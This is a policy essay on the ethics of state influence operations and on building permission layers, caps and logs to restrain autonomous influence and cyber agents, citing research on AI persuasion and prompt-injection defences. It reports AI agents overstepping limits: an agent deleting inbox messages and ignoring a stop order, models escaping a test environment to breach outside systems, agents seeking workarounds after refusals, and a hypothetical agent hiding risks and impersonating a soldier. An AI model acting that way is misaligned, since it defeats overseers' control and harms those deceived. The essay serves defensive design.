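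The benefit to be weighed against the risk of deaths was some loss of Chinese prestige. It is hard to see how that could outweigh even a modest risk, but the clearer failure is that the planners apparently never made the comparison. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," the first officer said. The Pentagon's procedures didn't require them to make it, either. As late as 2023, RAND found that the department had no formal way to consider the ethics of influence operations apart from legal review.

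It is uncertain whether the campaign was illegal, for a similar reason. It was prolonged and coordinated, but nobody has shown that it significantly undermined the Philippine vaccination effort. New Zealand also requires an intention to coerce, although it would sometimes infer one from the effects. The planners could deny that intention by saying that their target was China's reputation.

A senior defence official told Reuters that the Pentagon has since withdrawn parts of the 2019 order. Commanders must again work closely with American diplomats, and the policy restricts "broad population messaging". In its audit, the Pentagon criticised the main contractor for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. Better concealment would have made the campaign morally worse, because Filipinos would have had even less chance of finding out who was addressing them.

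### When the audience is the target

Of the tests, discrimination fits the campaign worst. In the botnet case, the clinic's patients are bystanders, and the acting state would prefer that they weren't there. The campaign, however, could work only by deceiving its Filipino readers. Its planners intended those readers to hold false beliefs, even if they did not intend any deaths.

The distinction between combatants and civilians gives poor guidance on influence. If civilians are immune from all deliberate influence, a state may not even broadcast accurate news to them, but if they are immune only from violence, it may tell them anything. RAND's three principles for influence are necessity, effectiveness and proportionality, and none of them concerns who the audience is.

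A replacement could depend on any of four things.

| Basis of protection | Who may not be deceived | The Philippine campaign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Anyone not responsible for the wrong that prompted the operation | Forbidden | Officials have to know who is in the audience |
| Vulnerability | People who are ill, frightened or dependent on one source of help | Forbidden | In a crisis almost everyone qualifies |
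| Subject | Anyone deciding about a protected matter, such as voting or vaccination | Forbidden | Lies about other subjects remain possible |
| Expected harm | Anyone whom the lie is likely to harm seriously | Unclear | Nobody can forecast the harm well |

Liability, Skerker's basis, comes closest to serving the purpose of the old distinction. It would allow a state to deceive the operatives who run a rival's fake accounts, but not the people who read those accounts. This limit can be loosened, however. Fabre extends liability to voters, and Bjola would sometimes accept harm to people who are not liable at all.

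Liability also can't justify deceiving people through public posts. Suppose a post reaches a million people, 200 of whom work on the rival's propaganda. Only one reader in 5,000 is liable, compared with one suspect server in 20 in the botnet case. An agent can examine servers one at a time and leave the uninvolved ones running, but it can't make a public post deceive only the liable readers. Deception justified by liability therefore has to stay in private channels, where officials can establish who the recipient is.

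A rule that protects certain subjects is cruder than one that protects people who are not liable, but it can be applied without knowing who the audience is. The national positions on non-intervention already suggest protecting elections, public health and public order. Combining the two rules would forbid all deception about those subjects, allow deception about other subjects only towards people who are liable, and allow open persuasion towards everyone. The United States could then have answered the Chinese story in Tagalog under its own name, and perhaps misled the operatives spreading it, but it could not have posed as a Filipino to warn other Filipinos off a vaccine.

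The combination is probably too strict for people whose government punishes them for reading foreign news. An accurate bulletin with no named source deceives them about its origin, but it may give them more chance to judge for themselves. An exception for such bulletins would be reasonable if someone outside the operation first checked that every statement was true. The posts about Sinovac would not have qualified for it, because the Filipinos who read them were free to hear from the United States openly.

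## Setting limits for influence agents

The soldiers and contractors behind the posts about Sinovac had to run their false accounts themselves. An AI agent could do the same work under a handful of supervisors, and could do things that no team of that size can. Limits for influence agents have to cover these new abilities as well as the kinds of deception people already used. Experiments now give a fairly good idea of which abilities change minds, but much less is known about their effect outside a study.

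### What autonomy changes

Unlike a broadcaster, an influence agent can write a different message for each reader. In a campaign against a port deal, it could discuss wages with a docker and fish stocks with a fisherman. It can also hold long conversations with thousands of people at once and answer each person's objections. Opponents can't rebut these exchanges because they are private, and there are too many for a reviewer to read them all.

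An agent can also run many identities. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme form, a "malicious AI swarm". Its agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. One danger is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is a useful guide only if those others reached it independently. Forty accounts with different styles and interests can look like forty people even when one government runs them all.

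The last change is that agents can adjust their messages continuously. An agent can try many versions of a message, keep whichever gets the best response, and repeat the process without anyone deciding to change the message. An official who approved the original messages may never have seen the ones sent a few days later.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from networks of simple automated accounts and from sets of false personas that people direct, like those in the Philippines. It concludes that the components of a swarm are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

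### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the models which view to argue for and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Under average conditions, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points.

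Conversation increased persuasion much more than personal tailoring did. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Giving the model information about the reader added less than half a point on average, and never more than one. The most persuasive strategy was to pack the conversation with facts or statements that looked like facts.

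More persuasive models were generally less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from the previous August, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 points lower. Under the conditions that persuaded people most, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seems more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims.

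*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes newer experiments that compared AI models with 56 elite debaters. The debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and a vote on the issues they would argue, but the models were still 4.6 points more persuasive. The models replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words a reply, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching.

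People in these conversations mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a rule about truth can't rely on readers to enforce it. The models' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Information was the best strategy for changing minds but the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised.

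### Persuasion is not reach

The researchers paid people to take part in all of these experiments, so they were guaranteed an audience. A foreign government has to get strangers to talk to its agent. If it manages this with one adult in a hundred, and each of them moves by 12.9 points, then unless those people persuade others, average opinion in the country moves by about 0.13 points. Some months later, the shift has shrunk to 0.02 points.

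Earlier influence campaigns struggled to reach people. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. According to LAist, Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, said that AI helped the operators of the first campaigns the company disrupted produce and translate more content, but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

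OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that reached further, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 for how far they spread beyond their own accounts, and few score above 2. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that the company gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

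The Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its local staff wrote much of its material and apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators also faked leaked documents and audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they faked a recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

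The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 articles under the invented names. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which few people liked or replied to.

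Neither campaign was a swarm, and OpenAI found that both closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. The Russian campaign got its reach from real researchers and the Iranian one from real editors. The ratings measure how far a story travelled, not how many people believed it, and OpenAI can see only what operators do with its own models. Still, the evidence suggests that limiting an influence agent's borrowed credibility would restrain it more than limiting how well it writes.

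### Seven candidate limits

Each moral test supports different limits. Legitimate authority supports naming the source, because people can't hold a government to account for a message they can't trace to it. Proportionality supports caps on the size and length of a campaign. Discrimination, redefined in terms of liability and protected subjects, supports the limits on using personas, targeting vulnerable people, and sending messages about health and voting. Last resort requires officials to show why an open campaign would fail before they relax any of these limits.

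| Limit | What it protects | How to check it | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements only | Readers' beliefs | Compare each statement with a file of approved facts | Slower replies, and some good stories are unusable |
| Disclosed or traceable source | Readers' ability to allow for the speaker's interests | Match each message to a named office or a sealed record | Readers who distrust the state stop reading |
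| No false personas | Readers' sense of how many people agree | Keep a register of every account and organisation involved | Most borrowed credibility |
| No targeting by vulnerability | People who are ill, frightened or grieving | Restrict the data the agent can use, then audit a sample of recipients | Some of the people who are easiest to move |
| No content on health or voting procedure | Lives and votes | Block these subjects and refer them to a person | Slow answers to false health stories |
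| Caps on audience and duration | Room for other voices, and a limit on the damage from mistakes | Count recipients, messages and days | Smaller and shorter campaigns |
| Check for spread to the home population | Citizens' control over their own government | Sample platforms at home and stop at a set number of readers | Many campaigns in widely spoken languages |

Instructing a model to tell the truth works better than might be expected. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Without the instruction, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered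 it by about 11, which was not statistically distinguishable from the original 12.9.

About 4 per cent of the model's claims against the theories were still false. At 12 checkable claims per conversation, that is roughly one false claim every two conversations, or 4,800 in a campaign of 10,000. A government that promises to tell the truth can't accept that many, so the agent should draw its factual claims from a file that people have checked. Software can then compare what the agent wrote with the file. Automated fact-checking is a useful second check, since its ratings in the 2025 experiments agreed closely but not perfectly with those of professionals.

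True statements can also mislead. Even when GPT-4o followed the instruction, it raised belief in the theories somewhat, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The nightly photographs of dock accidents would also pass a truth check. Reviewers therefore need to ask what a reader would conclude from the whole message and list the facts that would change that conclusion. The agent must include those facts every time.

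It is uncertain how much disclosure makes a message less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its persuasiveness. A label that names a foreign government is likely to matter more, because it gives readers a reason to doubt the speaker's motives. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert operations as hiding the true identity or intentions of those behind them, so a label such as "Regional Dialogue Project" would not be enough. Bulletins for people whose government punishes them for reading foreign news can omit the label if their source is traceable. An oversight body would hold a sealed record of who sent each bulletin and publish it after a fixed period.

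The rule against false personas also has to cover the recruitment of real people. The employees of the Social Research Center used their own names, so a register of invented identities would have missed them. An agent should not be able to recruit, pay or commission anyone who doesn't know which government it works for. Platforms can help enforce this limit by looking for suspicious coordination between accounts, which doesn't require them to decide what is true. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that approach, although they expect swarms to get better at imitating independent people.

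A ban on targeting by vulnerability might make agents only slightly less persuasive, since personal information added little in the 2025 experiments. But those experiments used information such as age, politics and existing opinions, not grief or debt, and they measured opinions rather than actions. The ban is also hard to enforce by checking only the data an agent receives, because an agent without medical records can still pick out people who may be vulnerable, for example by noticing who writes at three in the morning. Auditors should therefore check whom the agent spent its time on as well as what data it received.

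Health and voting procedure need a stricter rule. An influence agent can't write its own statements about either, even accurate ones, because a mistake can kill someone or keep them from voting before anyone corrects it. An agent that gives the wrong polling date does serious harm even if the message was intended to help. Officials can still publish accurate statements, such as one about a vaccine, under their government's name.

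Caps should apply to the pace of each conversation as well as to the audience. Limiting the agent to about 50 words every minute and a half would remove much of its advantage over a human advocate and give readers time to think. The agent could still talk to 10,000 people at once, so the cap on audience is still necessary, although neither cap controls what readers pass on to others.

The check on spread to the home population needs an absolute number as well as a percentage. If a campaign gets 2 million views and 1 per cent come from home, the government has addressed 20,000 of its own citizens. This matters less when the source is clear, because they can see who is speaking. But material can lose its label as it spreads back home. Schroeder and colleagues describe pro-Kremlin websites that seem to exist mainly for the programs that collect training text for language models. A claim that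 entered a model this way could reach citizens as a chatbot's answer, and sampling social media would not detect it.

### The conscripts

In an invented example, a government has good evidence that its neighbour is about to invade. It wants to persuade 20,000 conscripts in the neighbour's border garrisons to desert. Its message, sent under its own name, explains that an invasion is planned and that deserters who reach either of two crossing points will get shelter and may apply for asylum. It also warns that desertion is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Every conscript gets the same text, the agent uses a file of checked facts to answer questions, and the campaign ends after 30 days.

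This campaign passes all seven limits but still exposes people to danger. Officials have to weigh the conscripts who may go to prison because of it against the deaths an invasion would cause. For example, 100 conscripts might desert and the neighbour's police might catch ten of them.

Now the government lets the agent adjust its messages to produce as many desertions as possible. The warning about prison discourages people from deserting, so the agent soon drops it, though everything left in the message is true. The agent spends more time on conscripts who are already wavering, since the petition experiments suggest that they are the most likely to act. Many of them are frightened, and some have just lost a friend. Information does relatively little to make people act, so the agent replaces explanations with whatever works better. It might also start writing as if it were a soldier who has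 already crossed.

Suppose that 400 conscripts now desert and the police catch 120 of them, because many left without knowing the risk. Desertions have risen fourfold, but arrests have risen twelvefold. A supervisor who counted only desertions would see a great success and miss the problem. So would one who counted only the deserters who got away, because that number has risen from 90 to 280.

A register of accounts would expose the invented soldier. But checking each statement would not catch the missing warning, and banning the use of medical or family records would not stop the agent from finding the most frightened conscripts by trial and error. Nobody ordered these changes, but each follows from the agent's goal. The government therefore needs to limit what the agent may optimise.

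Officials could let the agent improve only how well people understand the message. They could test each version on volunteers and keep the one that leaves most of them able to state the penalty and the terms of asylum. The warning, the audience and the closing date would stay fixed. Comprehension is an imperfect target too, because an agent could raise its score by oversimplifying the terms, but hiding the danger would not raise it.

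With these invented numbers, that restriction means 190 fewer successful desertions, a real loss if an invasion is coming. An official might change the message for that reason, but would have to do so knowing how the change would affect the conscripts' chances.

### Is an honest agent useless?

Operators may object that an agent under these limits would achieve nothing. Schroeder and colleagues give this objection some support. They argue that well-meaning swarms could not simply counter malicious ones, because social media often rewards outrage and fear over careful argument, and ethical limits rule out the deception and impersonation that make malicious swarms effective. The campaigns that OpenAI disrupted in October also support the objection, since both gained their reach by misrepresenting themselves.

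This is a weak objection to telling the truth. Fabrication did not make models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, and Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to be truthful weakened its arguments against conspiracy theories little or not at all. They also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory made people much more willing to share posts rejecting it, while hearing the case for it had little effect on their willingness to share posts supporting it. An honest message may therefore be shared more widely than a false one that is equally convincing in private.

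The objection is much stronger when it comes to reach. An honest agent can't pose as a neighbour or place articles under an invented name, so it has to find readers through official accounts, labelled advertising, broadcasters and people who knowingly agree to help. This is slower and may fail completely where a government blocks foreign sources, so a state that accepts these limits will sometimes lose an argument to a rival that doesn't.

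How much a government loses under these limits depends on what it wants to say. A government with a good case against the port deal can publish the loan terms and have an agent answer questions about them at any hour. One that only wants to smear a rival will find an honest agent nearly useless, and the limits are meant to have that effect.

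## Writing the limits into an agent's permissions

A rule such as "suspend no server for more than an hour", or a register of an influence agent's accounts, restrains an agent only if something stops the agent from going beyond it. A rule-writer can put a limit in the model, in a permission layer between the model and the outside world, or in the organisation that runs the agent. Each can fail in a different way, so the important limits should be in more than one of these places.

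### The model, the permission layer and the organisation

Developers can train a model to respect a limit or state the limit in its instructions. Limits that depend on meaning can only be set in these ways, since no simple filter can tell that a message to conscripts has become misleading because it no longer mentions prison. But an agent may not follow its instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Training is also imperfect. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites evidence that leading models still grant access a task doesn't need and sometimes withhold access it does need.

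An opponent can also influence a model through what the model reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The gang might write in a file on one of its servers that a rival's server belongs to the gang, and the agent might believe this.

That kind of persuasion doesn't work on a permission layer, which typically fails because a rule is wrong or incomplete. Designers also tend to assume that the agent can't bypass the layer, which is a weak assumption for an agent built to break into networks. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recounts how OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in the summer of 2026 and breached outside companies' systems while pursuing a narrow test task. The layer should therefore run on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, and the agent's only route to the internet should pass through the layer.

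People in the organisation can decide whether an operation is worth running and notice when a rule no longer makes sense. But they are slow and get tired, and their superiors can change the procedure, as the Pentagon did when it let commanders bypass the diplomats who objected to the Sinovac campaign.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "control deficit" in which technical flaws, operators' distrust of agents and poor governance reinforce one another. For example, if the layer can settle few requests by itself, officers receive more of them and read each less carefully.

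### The ethical governor

Separate checking modules are older than language models. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues with first implementing ethical reasoning in a machine. Their "ethical governor" of 2009 checked each lethal action proposed by an armed drone against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property.

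The governor used a table to check proportionality. For each level of a target's military importance, the table set the most collateral damage allowed, from none at level 1 to high at level 5. Arkin's team made up the values for the demonstration. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) concludes that no known governor could work out whether a response is proportionate. The table doesn't contradict this, because whoever filled it in had already made the judgement and the software only looked up the answer. Even so, a table is useful because reviewers can argue about its values before anyone acts on them.

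*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how to ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly before it applies the rules. Arkin's team assumed that accurate identification would become possible. A rule that protects cemeteries doesn't work if the drone fails to recognise one. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) notes another limitation, which is that governors evaluate single actions or short plans rather than a whole course of behaviour.

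### Inside a permission layer

Modern designs start from least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this to the tools an agent can see, each use of a tool, the details of that use (such as the target), the data that comes back, and the authority the agent passes to its helpers. The botnet agent would have a tool for suspending servers but none for wiping them. It could use the tool only on listed addresses, and the data it received would show that a server carried medical traffic without including any patient's name.

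*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can misuse a credential that doesn't exist, however capable the agent is. This is convincing for the state's own tools and records. But a hacking agent may gain access to a foreign server without anyone issuing it a credential, so least privilege has to cover its network connections too.

Credentials should also expire quickly. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the layer issues a signed permission for each approved request, which lists the agent, action, target, declared purpose, number of uses and expiry time. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. If supervisors lose contact with the layer, the agent's authority soon expires on its own.

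The evidence that justified a permission can become outdated while the permission is still in force. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's authority depend on whether the evidence behind it still holds. If a new scan shows that the gang has left a server, the agent should immediately lose permission to suspend that server.

Budgets are harder to enforce when agents create helpers. Under AgentCap's rules, a helper gets the same action and target as its parent, with no more uses or time. That rule alone limits each helper but not the total, because an agent with five uses could give five to each of ten helpers. A quota shared across a fleet therefore needs a single counter. The layer also has to deduct each action before allowing it, or two agents could both see one use left and both take it.

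Officials should stop an agent by canceling its permissions in the layer, not by asking it to stop. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. If officials shut it down after it has suspended a shared server but before it restores the server, the outage continues. Each suspension should therefore end automatically, whether or not the agent is still running. Yazdinejad and colleagues similarly recommend that power grid engineers define in advance what a system falls back to when its sensors or limits fail. Staff should rehearse stopping the agent in the middle of a simulated operation, since a switch that works when the agent is idle may fail during an operation.

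The layer also needs a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so an outside body should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. AgentCap creates the record in the same step as the decision, so a forgotten logging command can't leave a decision unrecorded. The system in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also records which rule applied and a fingerprint of the policy in force, so a reviewer can tell whether somebody changed the policy halfway through.

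### What permission systems achieve in tests

Researchers have mostly tested these systems against prompt injection. A standard test, AgentDojo, has 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and 949 cases in which an attacker plants text to divert the agent.

CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models. One plans the task from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted material but can't use tools. Separate software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before each action. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), this stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks while the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without the defense. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest. The design has difficulty with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds, which is a serious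 limitation for exploring an unfamiliar network.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change during a task. A language model writes a list of allowed actions from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more, and the system blocks everything else. A logic program checks whether each revision narrows or widens the agent's permissions, and only widening needs approval. In the AgentDojo test, 6 per cent of revisions widened them. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent in AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent in a second test, even though the system approved every widening automatically. When a person reviewed the first list and every widening, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

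*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a response such as stopping or asking the user. The paper reports that hand-written rules caught over 90 per cent of unsafe code and stopped every hazardous action by a household robot. The robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

AgentCap, the newest of the four, adds a check that would help against the gang's planted file. It rejects a sensitive detail, such as the recipient of a payment, if only untrusted material supports it. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second test of 1,054 cases. Across all models and tests, protected agents under attack completed their tasks at a rate within 4.2 percentage points of that of unprotected agents. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once, so small differences may be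 due to chance.

The layer that checks an agent's actions adds too little delay to justify leaving it out. AgentSpec's checks take a few milliseconds, and those in *Deontic Policies* take under ten. An agent that takes three actions a second spends about 333 milliseconds on each, so a ten-millisecond check slows it by 3 per cent.

Most of the effort goes into writing good rules. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found none that fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. A state planning a cyber operation can give up low user effort because it has lawyers and engineers to do the work.

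None of these results comes from an agent hacking abroad. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that developers propose each enforcement system together with its own benchmark, which makes the systems hard to compare. The tests also mostly measure whether the agent's actions respect the policy, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates from whether the policy expresses what its author meant. If officials put the clinic's server on the target list by mistake, even flawless enforcement will let the agent take the clinic offline.

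### A policy for the botnet case

A plain-language policy for the botnet agent could have eight rules. The figures are illustrative.

1. The layer refuses any action that these rules do not allow.
2. The agent may act only on the 50 servers on the signed list, and only in countries that the approved plan covers.
3. The agent may suspend a listed server for up to one hour if two independent checks from the past 24 hours link it to the gang and the layer has confirmed that a working copy exists.
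4. The agent may not interrupt a server that has carried traffic for a medical, power, water or emergency service in the past 30 days. Nobody can waive this rule during the operation.
5. If another customer uses the server, or its traffic records are incomplete, the duty officer decides. No answer within 30 minutes counts as a refusal.
6. All the agents together may suspend at most five servers an hour.
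7. All permissions end after 48 hours, or immediately if a service outside the plan fails or a host government protests.
8. The layer records every request, decision and reason.

The layer allows an agent's request to suspend server 14 for one hour. The server is on the list and in an approved country. That morning's traffic analysis and the gang's rental records both point to it, and the layer finds a working copy. Complete traffic records show no other customer and no protected service. Agents have suspended two servers in the past hour, so the layer deducts a third suspension from the shared budget. It then issues a single-use permission, for server 14 only, that expires after 30 seconds. The suspension ends automatically after an hour.

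The layer **refuses** the same request for server 31. That server also passes the checks on the list, the country and the evidence, but it carried traffic for the clinic's booking system six days ago, so rule 4 applies. The agent may add that the clinic has a backup, which might be true, but the layer doesn't consider explanations.

The agent may then look for another way to reach its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to try alternatives after a refusal. Rule 4 covers any interruption because blocking all traffic to server 31 would harm the clinic as much as suspending it. Repeated attempts should also reduce the agent's authority. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30 per cent with each refusal. After two refusals the score is 0.39 and the agent can no longer change anything. After three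 it is 0.27 and the layer isolates the agent.

The proposal to suspend Server 22 goes to a human officer because the server has another customer whom nobody has identified, and nine days of its traffic records are missing. The officer sees the proposed action and its likely effect: "This will cut off an unknown customer for up to an hour. We cannot rule out a medical service." The officer asks an analyst to investigate. The analyst finds that the customer is a bakery taking orders online, and the host supplies the missing records, which show no protected service. The officer then approves a 20-minute suspension at night. The agent would need a new approval for 40 minutes.

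Other operations might need more reasons to refer a decision to a person. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose thresholds for time, confidence, risk and effects on outsiders. Crossing any one of them would restrict the system and bring in a person.

Checking each request separately is not enough, because permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose another version of the policy lets the agent copy any listed server and send evidence to the local police. If the agent builds the evidence file from a copy of server 31, it will give patients' records to a foreign police force without breaking a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. When the monitor could block actions, the share of cases in which one agent carried out an unsafe action fell from 43.3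 to 5.0 per cent.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval object, with reason, that nobody can supervise a machine working at this speed. An officer who spends two minutes on each request can review 30 an hour. An agent making three requests a second makes 10,800 an hour, so the officer could review fewer than three in every thousand.

People also approve too many requests even when they have time to consider them. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each decide on 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined effect, they approved 24 per cent. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequences may have helped further,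 but the study was too small to be sure. With the fuller prompt, decisions took about 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

The volunteers were not trained officers whose decisions could harm a foreign clinic, but experience may not help much. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request.

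Rules written in advance don't reliably stop an agent from exceeding its task if they only postpone the decision. Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day in which it attempted seven actions beyond its task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60 per cent of these. People who first wrote standing rules blocked only about 40 per cent, largely because 81 per cent of their rules were "ask me". Under standing rules, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and a person approved 133 of them at the time.

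A better remedy is to reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic has reported that confining its coding agent to a restricted environment cut approval prompts by 84 per cent. In the botnet policy, the layer settles the agent's thousands of minor requests and allows at most five suspensions an hour, so an officer could spend ten minutes on each and still review them all within the hour. The cap on consequential actions should therefore depend on how many a person can properly review, not on how many the agent can perform. This makes the operation much slower than the agent could manage. The delay is acceptable against fraud, but during an attack on a hospital only advance authorization is fast enough.

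Officers will still approve some unsafe requests. If they approve a quarter of them, as the volunteers did with the best prompt, approval can't be the clinic's only protection. Rule 4 therefore doesn't let the officer make an exception.

### Too rigid or too vague

Another objection is that any rule precise enough for software will be too rigid, while one flexible enough for real life will be too vague to enforce. In AgentSpec's experiments with machine-written rules, vague requirements led a language model to write one rule that blocked too much and another that blocked too little. Told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, the model banned all pouring, so a robot could no longer water a houseplant. Asked to protect critical system files, it wrote a rule that covered only the files in its examples.

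Rigidity matters less when a refusal does little harm. If the layer wrongly protects a gang's server, officials can return to it next week, but they can't give the clinic's patients back a missed appointment. A rule-writer can therefore be strict about actions that are hard to undo and more permissive about the rest. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions similarly, by reversibility and impact. Its approval gate applies the bans first, then the automatic permissions, and sends everything else to a person. For an operation abroad, refusing everything else is safer, because otherwise the officer would have to decide on every action the rule-writer failed to foresee.

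Policy languages can also handle exceptions without vague words. The one in *Deontic Policies* has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive an obligation in a stated case. An official could oblige the agent's operators to contact the hosting company first, but grant a dispensation if the company works with the gang. Anyone reviewing the operation could see who granted the dispensation and why.

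This works better for some moral tests than for others.

| Moral test | How well it translates | What software can check | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Well for protected lists, partly for identifying targets | Addresses and dated evidence | Whether the evidence is convincing |
| Legitimate authority | Partly | Whether a named official signed for this action | Whether that official had the right to |
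| Last resort | Partly | Whether each milder step has a dated entry | Whether the reasons are good |
| Proportionality | Well for caps, otherwise partly | Number and length of outages | Whether stopping the fraud is worth them |
| Probability of success | Partly | Whether earlier suspensions cut off the routers | Whether the gang will recover |
| Probability of escalation | Partly | Forbidden networks and pauses after a protest | How a host government will react |
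| Just cause | Hardly at all | Whether someone recorded a cause | Whether the wrong is serious enough |
| Right intention | Hardly at all | Whether the agent collected data it did not need | Why officials ordered the operation |

The software covers little of the last two tests, though its vocabulary can suggest otherwise. AgentCap requires each request to declare an "intent", but the agent supplies it, and the layer checks only that the policy allows that purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao state that the declaration is no evidence of good faith. If officials used the botnet operation as cover for copying a ministry's files from the same hosting company, the agent could label every request "disrupt botnet". The log might expose them later, but only if someone independent read it.

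### Eight guardrails for contractors' agents

In August 2026 Just Security published eight guardrails, meant as a minimum, for AI agents in the new American programme that lets companies disrupt foreign criminals' networks.

| Guardrail | What it would add in the botnet case |
|---|---|
| Testing on realistic simulated networks | Evidence of how the agent behaves before it reaches a real server |
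| Certification by senior officials and political leaders, with notice to Congress | Named people who answer for choosing this agent |
| Real-time monitoring | A warning when the agent strays |
| Built-in means to intervene, constrain or shut down, with training | A way to act on the warning |
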